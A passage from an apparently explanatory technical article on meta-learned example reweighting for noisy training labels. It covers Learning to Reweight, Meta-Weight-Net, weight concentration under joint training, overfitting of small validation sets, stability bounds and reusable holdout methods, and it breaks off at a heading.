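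aᵢ = g_val · gᵢ

This number is the example's alignment. Three images with alignments of 3, 2 and −1 would get weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

In a simple network, the alignment is high when a training image resembles the validation images and its label pushes the classifier the same way as theirs. A raincoat labelled "dress" resembles the correctly labelled raincoats in the validation set, but its label pushes the classifier the opposite way, so its alignment with them is negative.

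The method discards the weights after each step, so an image's weight in one batch doesn't carry over to the next time it appears. Ren and colleagues also prove that the validation loss never rises if the training steps are small enough and each one uses the whole validation set. The proof covers only the validation examples, not new ones.

When the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 50%, the method's accuracy fell by about 6 points, while that of ordinary training fell by more than 40. But this robustness does not always come from learning the weights. Ren and colleagues also tested random weights, drawing each from a bell curve and setting negative values to zero, which drops about half of every batch at random. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong and the errors spread over all classes, random weights reached 86.1% accuracy and learned ones 86.9%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 58.0%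 and 61.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights make it harder for the classifier to memorise errors. Learned weights helped far more when all the wrong labels named one class, reaching 86.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.5% for random weights.

### Meta-Weight-Net

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate weights with a small network that takes only the classifier's loss on an example and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units, which is enough to approximate almost any smooth curve from loss to weight.

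In each round, the classifier first takes a trial step with the current weights. The method then measures the validation loss after that step and adjusts the weight network to lower it. Finally, the classifier undoes the trial step and takes a real one with the new weights. Unlike in Learning to Reweight, the weight network's parameters carry over from round to round.

The network's learned curves match the older rules. It gave high-loss examples more weight when classes were unequal in size and less weight when labels were wrong. On Clothing-1M, the weight rose with the loss at first and then fell, so fairly hard examples counted more than the easiest or hardest ones. With 7,000 clean validation images, accuracy on that dataset was 73.7%, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training.

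Shu and colleagues also compared the two methods on CIFAR with errors spread over all classes, using 1,000 clean validation images:

| Dataset and wrong labels | Ordinary training | Learning to Reweight | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 95.6% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 68.1% | 86.9% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 53.1% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 80.0% | 73.0% | 78.8% |
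| CIFAR-100, 40% | 51.1% | 60.8% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 30.9% | 48.2% | 58.8% |

In the rows without wrong labels, where there is nothing to remove, Learning to Reweight lost seven points on CIFAR-100 and Meta-Weight-Net lost only about one. Ren and colleagues had seen a small loss of this kind in their own tests and attributed it to the validation set, which is a small sample with its own biases.

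Shu and colleagues attribute their better results to steadier weights. They followed ten mislabelled images through training and found that the weights from Learning to Reweight fluctuated much more between passes than their own. The drawback is that their selector always gives the same weight to two examples with the same loss. If a correctly labelled image of a transparent raincoat and an image of a jacket mislabelled "raincoat" both have a loss of 2, the selector cannot keep one and drop the other.

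### What one step of the hypergradient favours

Meta-Weight-Net as published divides the weighted losses by the number of examples in the batch, so an example gains weight whenever its alignment is positive, even if no other example loses weight. The bilevel formula in the first section divides by the sum of the weights instead, so raising one example's weight reduces the other examples' shares of the total.

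Let S be the sum of the weights and pᵢ = wᵢ/S the share of example i. The trial step with step size η is

θ′ = θ − η Σₖ pₖ gₖ

Now raise wᵢ by a small amount ε. The share of example i grows, and all the shares shrink slightly because S is larger. Together these changes alter the weighted average gradient by (ε/S)(gᵢ − Σₖ pₖ gₖ), so θ′ moves by −η times that amount. Taking the dot product with the validation gradient at θ′ gives the change in the validation loss. Dividing by ε then gives the hypergradient:

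∂L_val/∂wᵢ = −(η/S)(aᵢ − ā)

where ā = Σₖ pₖ aₖ is the average alignment, weighted by the current shares. The selector moves against this derivative, so its update is

wᵢ ← wᵢ + (c/S)(aᵢ − ā)

where c is the product of the two step sizes. In words, an example gains weight if its gradient agrees with the validation gradient more than the current weighted average does. Otherwise it loses weight, even if training on it would help.

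Take three examples with alignments of 3, 2 and 1, all of them helpful. Each starts with a weight of 1, so the average is 2. The first example gains weight, the third loses some, and the second stays where it is. But the average has now risen above 2, so the second example starts to lose weight as well. The table follows this with c = 0.3 and no weight allowed below zero:

| Updates | First (3) | Second (2) | Third (1) | Average alignment |
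|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 2.28 |
| 8 | 1.62 | 0.77 | 0 | 2.68 |
| 12 | 1.76 | 0.39 | 0 | 2.82 |
| 16 | 1.82 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

After 16 updates, the first example has all the weight. The sum of the weights has also fallen from 3 to 1.82, which makes each update larger because of the division by S.

Putting all the weight on one example is the right choice for a single small step. The validation loss after the trial step is roughly L_val(θ) − ηā, so the selector lowers it by raising the weighted average alignment ā, which is highest when all the weight is on the example with the largest alignment. The reward for Feng and colleagues' sentence selector favoured keeping one sentence for the same reason. Repeating this choice over many steps is a mistake, because a classifier that trains only on the first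 example never learns what it could from the other two.

### The one-hot theorem and where it stops

Du, Zhao and Li (2026) proved a theorem about this competition in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*. (Their work is separate from the language-model study by Du, Li and Yang in the first section.) They let the weights change continuously but not fall below a floor of zero or more. If the alignments stay constant and one example's alignment is larger than all the others, that example's share tends to 1 and every other share tends to 0. In the limit, the shares form a one-hot vector, which has a single one and zeros elsewhere.

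With a floor of zero, this happens in finite time. With a positive floor, the time to bring the other examples' combined share down to ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε³, so reaching 1% could take up to a thousand times as long as reaching 10%. The size of the winner's lead affects only the speed, so an example with an alignment of 3.00 eventually beats one with 2.99.

Du and colleagues give three reasons why real training stops short of putting all the weight on one example. The classifier gradually fits the favoured example, which shrinks that example's gradient and therefore its alignment. The selector doesn't converge between classifier updates, so the alignments change before one example can take all the weight. Finally, a selector network gives similar weights to similar examples, so it can hardly single one out.

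Their measurements nevertheless show the predicted drift. In batches of 64 or 256 examples, the largest weight grew to between a twentieth and a quarter of the total, while the average weight fell. They also tracked the effective batch size, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is example i's share of the total weight. It equals the number of examples when all shares are equal and 1 when one example has all the weight. If one example in a batch of 64 has a quarter of the weight and the other 63 share the rest equally, the effective batch size is 14.

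The theorem applies most directly to methods that both carry weights over between batches and divide by their sum, so it does not describe the two earlier methods exactly. Du and colleagues treat Learning to Reweight as essentially their setting, but its weights start again from zero in every batch, so an early lead cannot grow. For alignments of 3, 2 and 1, it would assign shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 each time. The original Meta-Weight-Net does not divide by S, so one example can gain weight without the others losing any.

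### Weights that move faster than the classifier

Ivanova and Ablin study a method that keeps one weight for each training example across updates. At each update, it multiplies every weight by an exponential factor that is larger for better-aligned examples, then divides the weights by their sum. Small differences therefore compound quickly. If the exponents of two examples differ by 0.1 at every update, the ratio of their weights grows about 22,000-fold in 100 updates.

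The result depends on how fast the weights change relative to the classifier. If the weights change very slowly, the classifier stays close to its best fit for the current weights, and the weights follow nearly the same path as if the classifier had been trained to convergence after every change. If the weights change much faster, they settle while the classifier has barely changed, and the classifier then trains on the examples that remain selected.

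Suppose the classifier and the weights have both stopped changing. All the examples that still have weight must then have the same score, because otherwise the higher-scoring ones would keep gaining weight relative to the others. The score of example i is gᵢ · u, where u is the validation gradient adjusted for the curvature of the training loss. If the classifier has p parameters, u consists of p numbers. Giving l examples the same score means satisfying l equations with those p numbers, which is generally impossible when l is larger than p. So if the weights settle at all, generally no more than p examples keep any weight.

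This limit is severe for a model with two parameters and 500 training examples, but it has no effect on a modern network with more parameters than examples. Ivanova and Ablin found that the number of examples kept can be much smaller than the limit. When all examples have the same curvature, usually only one is kept, and the same happened in most of their small random simulations. They did not prove that the weights always converge, and some simulated runs seemed to oscillate forever.

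In one of their experiments, the 500 training points came from two clusters, each with its own linear relation between input and output, and the 100 target points came only from the first. Between about 1,000 and 5,000 updates, the weights correctly favoured the first cluster and were still well spread. A model fully trained with those weights would have been accurate. But the jointly trained model adapted to the weights too slowly. By the time it caught up, a few points held most of the weight, so it ended with a large error.

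They also tested 8,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, each with a 90% chance of having a wrong label. With ten classes and random errors, an image of a 3 was equally likely to have any of the ten labels, so the labels as a whole carried no information. Training on everything gave about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The selector had to use a clean set to find the about 800 correct labels.

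The outcome depended on the ratio of the weights' learning rate to the classifier's:

| Ratio | Result after 12,000 updates |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Weights have hardly moved; accuracy around 10% |
| 0.1 to 100 | Weights pick out the correct labels; accuracy close to training on those alone |
| Well above 100 | Weights concentrate, in the extreme on one image; accuracy falls |

Training at a ratio of 0.1 was about 1,000 times slower than at 100, so the practical range is narrower than the working range. In another test with a fixed classifier learning rate, only a very narrow range of ratios gave a good result quickly. These ratios do not transfer to other methods because they depend on the scale of the weights and gradients.

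The MNIST classifier was linear and had 7,840 parameters (784 pixels times ten classes, without constant terms), so the theoretical limit would have allowed it to keep nearly all 8,000 images. The weights could still end up on one image, which suggests that the counting argument understates the problem.

Ivanova and Ablin give two reasons why these results don't contradict proofs that joint training solves the bilevel problem. First, the proofs require the weights to change slowly enough relative to the classifier, but the threshold depends on quantities that nobody can compute in practice. (The paper prints the ratio of the two speeds upside down, but its theorem needs slow weights.) Second, the proofs show only that the hypergradient goes to zero. This can happen at a poor solution, and some of the points where it happens have very concentrated weights. The convergence theorem for Meta-Weight-Net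 also shows only that the hypergradient goes to zero.

In a follow-up, Grangier and colleagues made joint selection practical at scale by focusing on examples likely to help most. Their results were mixed, so they also proposed a simple test to predict when the approach will work.

### A selector with a noisy gradient

Concentration also makes the selector harder to train. When a few examples dominate a batch, the selector's update depends heavily on which examples the batch contains. Du and colleagues measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average update divided by the variance between batches. Their selector's ratio was about a tenth of the classifier's.

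Their analysis traces the noise to batches in which one example is much better aligned than the rest. In such a batch, the lower bound on how strongly the update reacts to that example's weight scales with 1/S², where S is the sum of the weights, so halving S quadruples the bound. They recommend a larger batch because it has a larger sum. The proof shows only that this raises the upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, which does not guarantee a higher ratio, but the ratio did rise in their measurements.

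The experiments tested the idea on image classification with mismatched training and target data, using Waterbirds, CelebA (faces), a texture dataset and PACS, which tests transfer between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. About half of the training images were synthetic, and the selector had to decide which images would help on the target.

Their selector received a range of features rather than the loss alone. These included an image's similarity to its nearest neighbours in the training and validation sets, its distance from the centre of its class, and how often a separate classifier had learned and then forgotten it. The selector also received the image's label and whether the image was real or synthetic.

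| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection | 68.26% |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 68.84% |
| Classifier trained on the validation set, used as a filter | 70.86% |
| New features, batch of 64 | 70.96% |
| New features, batch of 256 | 72.68% |
| New features, batch of 1,024 | 73.75% |
| Raw image as input, batch of 1,024 | 68.20% |
| Loss as only input, batch of 1,024 | 69.85% |
| Classifier's own features as input, batch of 1,024 | 71.77% |

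The full method beat training without selection on all four datasets, by as much as 11.7 points on Waterbirds. Meta-Weight-Net helped on some targets but hurt on others, such as sketches, where it reached 72.7%, compared with 76.6% without selection.

Larger batches and better inputs both helped, and they helped more together. At a batch size of 64, the new features alone gained 2.7 points over no selection. With a batch size of 1,024 and only the loss as input, the gain was 1.6 points, and with both changes it was 5.5. A large batch did not help a selector that took raw images as input, probably because its three small layers could not learn useful features from pixels.

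The Meta-Weight-Net version in this comparison used a batch of 64, took only the loss as input, and did not divide by the sum of the weights. It therefore lacked the competition in the theorem, so its weak result can't be attributed to concentration. The experiment shows that the full method works better, but not how much of the gain comes from spreading the weights.

As with DVRL, the validation labels were useful even without joint training: a simple filter trained on them beat Meta-Weight-Net.

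Du and colleagues repeated the test on Waterbirds, CelebA and the texture dataset with only five validation images per class. The selector's average accuracy fell from 65.4% to 61.5%, but remained above the 57.8% without selection and the 58.6% for the filter. Meta-Weight-Net fell slightly below no selection, at 57.0%. A selector with good inputs can therefore improve accuracy even with a small validation set, though a larger one helps.

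### Slower weights, larger batches and early stopping

Slower weight updates have the best theoretical support, because they keep the classifier close to its best fit for the current selection. Shu and colleagues set the weight network's learning rate to 0.001 in their noise experiments, where the classifier's rate started at 0.1, and to 0.00001 in their experiments with unequal classes. But a rate that is safe for one dataset may be too fast or too slow for another, and Ivanova and Ablin's thousandfold slowdown shows how much a cautious rate can lengthen training. The clothes shop could try several rates in short runs and track the effective number of examples in each, using the same formula as for the effective batch size.

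Larger batches have direct experimental support, but they use more memory. Du and colleagues fitted a batch of 256 on a single large graphics card, with accuracy about one point lower than with a batch of 1,024. They mention techniques that would imitate a large batch with less memory, but did not test them. Peak weights were lower in their larger batches partly because an equal share falls from 1/64 in a batch of 64 to 1/256 in a batch of 256, so the rise in accuracy is better evidence that large batches help.

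A shared selector network is also a safeguard, because it cannot easily single out one example. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (Holtz, Weng and Mishne, 2022) compared such a network with weights set directly from each example's alignment. The classifiers trained on images altered to fool them, and the final test used a strong set of attacks on 1,000 images. For the larger classifier and the larger permitted alterations, accuracy was 51.4% with the network, 42.9% with direct weights and 48.0% with no weighting. Direct weights did worse than no weighting in all four settings. The network also received different information about each example, so smoother weights may not explain the whole difference.

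Holtz and colleagues also used early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out examples stops improving. They set aside 1,000 images to train the weights and another 1,000 to choose the stopping point. Separating the two sets is sensible because the selector has already adapted to the first, but they did not report a comparison without this separation. Ren and colleagues found early stopping unnecessary for Learning to Reweight, whose accuracy stayed level until the end of training, though this may not hold for weights that accumulate.

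In Ivanova and Ablin's two-cluster experiment, the weights were good between 1,000 and 5,000 updates, but the jointly trained model had not yet adjusted to them. Freezing the weights at that point and continuing to train the model would have been better than stopping both early.

### Retraining on the final selection

A more thorough remedy is to discard the jointly trained classifier and train a new one on the final selection. *Learn2Augment* (Gowda, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches. Its selector chooses pairs of videos to combine into new training examples for action recognition, with the person and objects from one placed on the background of the other. The selector learns by REINFORCE from the classifier's validation loss. On UCF101, a set of short action videos, retraining consistently outperformed joint training, whatever share of the data had labels.

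One likely reason is that a jointly trained classifier has also learned from the selector's early, poor choices. But Gowda and colleagues also kept the final selection from shrinking by fixing the number of new videos in advance and taking the pairs with the highest scores. Accuracy peaked at about 1,200 new videos when a tenth of the data had labels and at about 2,000 when a fifth did. A selector with freely learned weights has no such minimum, so its final selection could leave only a handful of examples for retraining.

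Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, show how badly that can go. They studied dataset distillation, which learns a few artificial training examples that should replace a large real dataset. The examples play the role of the selection, and accuracy on the real data provides the signal. The table gives results for a linear classifier that had to learn all ten MNIST digits from a single artificial image, or from ten:

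| Training | One image | Ten images |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier restarted after every change to the images | 30.7% | 89.1% |
| Joint training | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Joint training, then a new classifier on the final images | 12.9% | 17.1% |

A single image cannot contain enough information for 90.8% accuracy. The image changed throughout joint training, and the classifier retained information from each version. A new classifier trained only on the last version did little better than guessing.

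This memory is an example of implicit bias, a preference that comes from the training procedure rather than the objective. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and small updates lead it to a solution close to its previous one. It therefore keeps what it learned from earlier selections unless that conflicts with the current one. Vicol and colleagues show that the effect disappears if each selection has only one best classifier and training reaches it every time. Weights still concentrated in Ivanova and Ablin's models, which had a single best fit for any set of weights, so concentration does not require multiple solutions.

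Both effects can occur in the same run, and the classifier's accuracy then doesn't show how few examples still have weight. In the MNIST test with 90% wrong labels, the classifier remained far better than one trained only on the single image that still had weight, because it had learned from many others before their weights vanished. An engineer who looked only at its accuracy might conclude that the final weights were reasonable.

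Retraining can therefore test the selection as well as remedy the problem. If the new classifier does at least as well as the jointly trained one, the selection is good by itself. If it does much worse, the engineer can keep the jointly trained classifier but should not reuse the example weights for another model. Example weights from before the effective number of examples collapsed may also be a better basis for retraining than the final ones.

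### Why a larger validation set would not prevent it

Unlike validation overfitting, which comes from chance features of a small validation set, weight concentration comes from the alternating updates to the two models. If the shop had a million checked photographs instead of 300, the validation gradient would almost exactly match the gradient on new photographs of the same kind, and the selector could no longer benefit from an accidental surplus of red dresses. But some training photographs would still have higher alignments than others, and repeated one-step updates would shift the weight towards them.

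Slower weight updates can prevent weight from concentrating on a few examples without any change to the validation set, whereas more validation data mainly helps against overfitting. A fresh batch of validation photographs reveals an overfitted selector, even if thousands of training photographs still have weight. When a classifier has learned from too few photographs, the effective number of examples is low and the classifier tends to do poorly on both the old and the fresh batch.

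One run can have both problems. If only a few dozen training photographs keep their weight, which ones do can depend on small chance features of the validation set. The shop could check this by repeating the selection with a different 300 validation photographs and comparing which training photographs keep their weight each time.

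## How a small validation set is overfitted, measured in data reweighting

Choosing among many candidates is enough to overfit a validation set, even without gradients or a feedback loop. Suppose the clothes shop trains 1,000 classifiers on 1,000 different selections, and every one of them has a true accuracy of exactly 80%. On 100 validation photographs, each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of

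√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which here is a score of 93%. The exact binomial calculation gives about 92%, because very high scores are rarer than under a bell curve. With 10,000 photographs, the standard deviation is only 0.4 points and the best score is about 81.3%.

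| Validation photographs | Best of 1,000 scores | True accuracy of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 80% |
| 300 | 87% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 81.3% | 80% |

Real selections resemble each other, so their scores are correlated and the best one is less inflated. The inflation also grows slowly with the number of candidates. With a million candidates instead of a thousand, the best score would lie 4.86 standard deviations above the mean.

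### From a list of candidates to a gradient

A search overfits a validation set much more if it uses the scores to combine candidates than if it only picks the best one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on a machine-learning competition's leaderboard. The task has two classes, and the attacker submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each example. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, the best single submission would score about 52.6%. By a bell-curve approximation, the vote would score about 61%, although its true accuracy is still 50%. The attacker's advantage grows with √(k/n) for k submissions and n labels, whereas picking the best of k gains only about √(log k / n).

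A gradient provides still more information, because it has a separate value for every weight. Take 2,000 example weights that have no real effect on the classifier's accuracy. On a small validation set, each will appear to help or harm a little by chance, so the validation loss will have a small slope with respect to each weight. If these slopes are independent and equally large on average, the best of 1,000 random steps lowers the validation loss by 3.24 units, where one unit is the typical effect of a random step. A gradient step of the same length lowers it by √2000, or about 45 units. One gradient step therefore overfits about 14 times as much as the best of 1,000 random steps. In practice, similar training images have related slopes, so the real ratio is smaller.

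### Two thousand weights and 200 validation images

The clearest measurements come from *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, in which Bao, Wu and colleagues reweighted handwritten digits from MNIST. They randomly drew 2,000 images for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and gave each training image a wrong label with probability one half. The classifier was a network with one hidden layer of 256 units and about 200,000 parameters in total.

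The selector consisted of one number λᵢ per training image, which a logistic function turned into a weight between 0 and 1. Each outer step started the classifier from the same initial parameters, trained it for K inner steps with the current image weights, and computed the validation loss. The method then differentiated that loss through all K steps and moved the 2,000 numbers against the hypergradient. After T outer steps, it returned the final weights and the classifier trained with them. This was not joint training in the strict sense, because the classifier restarted at each outer step and kept nothing from its training with earlier weights.

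When both T and K were large, the validation loss kept falling while the test loss rose. When they were small, the method underfitted because the selector had not learned enough from the validation images. The gap between validation and test loss grew with K from K = 64 upwards. Lowering the classifier's learning rate from 0.3 to 0.1 delayed overfitting, which then required 1,024 inner steps. The amount of training between outer steps therefore seems to matter more than the number of steps.

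With 200 validation images, there are only about 20 for each digit. If one of them is a 4 that looks like a 9, the selector can lower the validation loss by giving more weight to similar training images labeled "4", including some mislabeled 9s. Those wrong labels make the classifier worse on 1,000 new images.

Bao and colleagues also tried random search, which draws T sets of weights, trains a classifier with each, and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. They call this cross-validation, although it uses one fixed split of the data. Random search did not overfit noticeably, even with large T and K, largely because it could hardly optimise 2,000 weights. Its validation loss was clearly higher than that of the gradient method, and they suggest that this explains its relatively poor test loss.

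The same happened when the outer problem was to learn image features instead of example weights. The task was to recognise 100 kinds of handwritten symbols, with 500 training images and 100 validation images. The outer problem had about 200,000 parameters, and the gradient method overfitted at K = 256. Random search did not clearly lower the validation loss even after 10,000 attempts.

Random search did better than the gradient method on a small regression problem with only four outer parameters, ten training examples and two validation examples. Both methods fitted the validation examples about equally well, but the gradient method overfitted much more and had the higher test loss. So overfitting does not require thousands of weights. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of outer parameters, because the task and the amount of data also changed.

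### What the stability bound predicts

Bao and colleagues explain these results through stability. A method is β-stable if replacing any one validation example changes its expected loss on any example by at most β. They prove that the average gap between a β-stable method's validation loss and its loss on new examples is at most β. If no single validation example has much influence, the selector cannot have fitted the peculiarities of any one of them.

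For a selector that takes T gradient steps, each based on a randomly chosen validation example, they derive

β = (2cL²/m) · [((Ts / 2cL²)^κ − 1)/κ + 1]

Here m is the number of validation examples and s is the range of possible losses. L limits how fast the validation loss can change with the selector's parameters, and the selector's learning rate at step t must be at most c/t. The exponent κ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with c and with the curvature of the validation loss. The bound grows roughly like T^κ/m, so doubling the number of validation examples roughly halves it, while more outer steps raise it.

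The number of inner steps, K, affects the bound through L and the curvature. Both can grow exponentially with K, because each step can amplify the effect of a small change in the weights on the classifier. The bound can therefore grow like (1 + ηγ)^(2K)/m, where η is the classifier's learning rate and γ measures the curvature of its training loss. If the training loss is convex, the bound grows only quadratically in K, and if it is strongly convex, the bound does not grow with K.

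Random search has a simpler bound, s√(ln T / 2m). It barely grows with T but shrinks only with the square root of m. To compare the two, the table sets κ to one half and every unknown constant to one, with losses between 0 and 1:

| T | m | Gradient method, √T/m | Random search, √(ln T / 2m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 1.58 | 0.17 |
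| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.054 |

These values only illustrate the shape of the bounds. The gradient method looks better with many validation examples and a moderate number of steps, while random search looks better in long runs on small validation sets. An upper bound can be far above the actual gap, so a higher bound does not prove that a method overfits more.

The bound is fairly realistic for random search. With 1,000 candidates and 100 validation examples, it allows 19 points of inflation, compared with 12 in the calculation at the start. Bao and colleagues used random search when they measured the 1/√m shrinkage mentioned in the first section, so their result does not confirm the 1/m rate for gradients.

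The gradient bound is much looser. When κ is close to one, the formula reduces to about sT/m. With 200 validation images, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss after 200 outer steps and becomes uninformative. The exponential form is worse. If ηγ were only 0.03, 512 inner steps would multiply the bound by about 10¹³. The theorem also requires the selector's learning rate to shrink, which Bao and colleagues acknowledge differs from practice.

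### When the classifier carries on

Two later studies analysed joint training, in which the classifier is not restarted. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2022) also argues that the earlier proof is flawed because it treats the trained classifier as independent of the weights. This objection seems doubtful, since the earlier paper's appendix explicitly limits how fast the classifier changes with the weights. But the earlier theorem does not cover a classifier that keeps training without restarts, so joint training needs its own analysis.

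Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, provide another. Both studies repeated the digit experiment with 2,000 training images and half the labels wrong:

| | Bao and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Classifier after each outer step | Restarts | Carries on | Carries on |
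| Classifier's learning rate | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Batch size | 100 | 32 | 8 |
| Reported overfitting | Many inner and outer steps | 8 inner steps per outer step | 32 inner steps, after 3,000 outer steps |

The studies differ in several settings, so the table cannot show how much a larger validation set helps, but it does show that 1,000 or even 2,000 validation images do not rule out overfitting. If the shop's data matched Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it would have as many checked photographs as unreliable ones and could just train on the checked ones.

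Ding and colleagues also lowered the classifier's learning rate to 0.001 and used between 64 and 256 inner steps. Test loss was comparable to that of the shorter inner runs, though the gap varied more. This again suggests that the effect of the number of inner steps depends on the learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the validation set, with one inner step per outer step. Validation and test error were both higher with only 500 validation images. They take this as evidence that larger sets reduce the gap between the two errors. But if overfitting were the only effect, validation error should have been lower with the smaller set, because it is easier to fit. The 500 images may also have been harder or given the selector a poorer signal.

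The bounds and the measurements agree on the direction: more outer steps and more training between them tend to widen the gap, and more validation examples should narrow it. They do not agree on its size. For nonconvex problems such as neural networks, Ding and colleagues derive a bound of the order

K^a · T^(1 − a) / m, with a = 1/(Kcl + 1)

where c again limits the learning rates and l measures curvature. As K grows, a approaches zero and the bound approaches T/m, so it is of little use once the outer steps outnumber the validation examples.

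For the same kind of algorithm, Zhang and colleagues' bound contains the factor (√2)^T, which is about 10¹⁵ after only 100 outer steps. (T still counts outer steps here, although both papers write K for those and T for the inner steps.) The bounds differ partly because only Ding and colleagues assume a bounded loss. The shop could not use either bound to decide when to stop training, so it has to measure the loss on photographs the selector has not used.

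### Penalties on the weights and on the classifier

The simplest safeguard is to make it costly for the selector to respond to small effects. Bao and colleagues added a penalty of (μ/2)Σλᵢ² to the validation loss and, separately, a penalty of (ν/2)Σθⱼ² to the classifier's training loss. The selector's update then becomes

λᵢ ← (1 − αμ)λᵢ − α · ∂L_val/∂λᵢ

where α is the selector's learning rate. Without a validation gradient, λᵢ shrinks towards zero, which corresponds to a weight of ½ for every image. To keep a weight away from ½, the validation loss has to keep pushing it.

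With μ = 0.01, if the slope for one image stays at −0.001, λᵢ settles at 0.1 and the weight at 0.52. If the slope stays at −0.03, they settle at 3 and 0.95. Without the penalty, either slope would eventually drive the weight towards 1. The penalty therefore suppresses weak effects more than strong ones, and many chance effects are weak. It may also suppress real but weak effects, such as those of a rare kind of raincoat.

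The penalty on the classifier works indirectly, by keeping the classifier's parameters small, which reduces how strongly a change in the data weights can affect the validation loss. In the theory, this lowers L and the curvature, while the penalty on the selector lowers κ.

In most of the experiments, either penalty reduced overfitting, and within a certain range, larger penalties worked better. Neither penalty was clearly better across the two tasks. Using both was usually slightly worse than using the better one alone, and an inner penalty of ν = 0.1 could make training unstable. Bao and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties on a separate set of images, as large as the validation set. Choosing it on the validation set would have favoured penalties that were too weak.

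### Early stopping and fresh examples

Early stopping needs a third set of checked examples, apart from the validation and test sets. The shop could divide its 300 validation photographs into 200 for the selector's gradients and 100 for deciding when to stop (the stopping set). After every 100 outer steps, it would save both models and measure the classifier's loss on the stopping set. Once the loss had risen for several checks in a row, it would return to the saved models with the lowest loss. It would still use the test set for the final measurement, because picking the best of 30 saved versions slightly inflates that version's score on the stopping set.

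This should work well when the test loss first falls and later rises, as it did in the digit experiments. However, it leaves a smaller validation set, which the selector overfits sooner. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) describes a similar arrangement in six Kaggle competitions. Competitors tuned their models on one validation set but saw only a summary score on a second. There was surprisingly little overfitting to the first set. The paper suggests that competitors may have noticed overfitting in time because their score on the second set fell, but it did not test this explanation.

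Fresh validation examples address the problem more directly. They can reveal overfitting, as the first section explained, and the selector can then train on them too. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) likewise recommends keeping several test sets for a series of benchmark rounds and using each one as a validation set after its round.

The benefit lasts only as long as new labelled photographs are added. Rotating through the same three batches of 100 photographs is much the same as using one set of 300, because the selector returns to each batch after adapting to it. If every outer step used new photographs, the selector would be minimising the expected loss on new data, and there would be no fixed set to overfit. Labelling that many photographs is usually too expensive.

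### The reusable holdout

When fresh labels are too expensive, the shop can limit how much information each check reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout. It stands between the analyst and a held-out set and works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a function that gives each example a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct prediction.
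2. Thresholdout computes the function's average on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, the analyst receives the training average.
4. If they differ by more, the analyst receives the held-out average plus noise, and Thresholdout deducts one from a budget B.
5. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

In the third step, the analyst learns only that the two averages are close. The noise in the other steps hides the influence of any single held-out example. The methods for doing this come from differential privacy, a theory of releasing statistics without exposing individual records.

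The guarantee is that, with probability 1 − δ, every answer before the budget runs out is within τ of the true average. For q questions, the held-out set needs an order of

(ln(q/δ)/τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(q/δ)/τ))}

examples. The number of questions enters only through a logarithm, so it can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set. The number of questions that reveal overfitting can grow only a little more slowly than its square.

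The constants make the guarantee impractical for the shop. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 10 points, a budget of 10 and a 5% risk of failure, the theorem's conditions require about 17 million held-out examples. With 100 photographs, Thresholdout could still limit how much information leaks, but the guarantee would not apply.

Thresholdout's usual form also assumes that training and held-out data come from the same source. If a third of the training labels are wrong, the two averages will differ even without overfitting, and every question will use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that an estimate from another source can replace the training average. The shop could use the average on the 200 photographs that train the selector, and keep the other 100 as Thresholdout's held-out data. A difference between the two averages would then be a sign of overfitting.

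However, Thresholdout is a poor source of gradients. With 2,000 weights and 3,000 outer steps, the selector would need six million separate slopes, and the budget soon runs out if many of them differ from the first estimate. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the mechanism can handle grows only quadratically with the size of the holdout set. For 300 examples, that is on the order of 90,000, ignoring constant factors.

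Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which answers any yes-or-no question about the held-out set until it has given a fixed number of "yes" answers. This suits early stopping, where the question is whether the loss has risen too far. If training ends at the first "yes", few sequences of answers are possible, so little information about the set leaks. If a check would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on a fresh set, their theorem limits that chance to 2.1% on a set already used for 19 checks.

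### The Ladder

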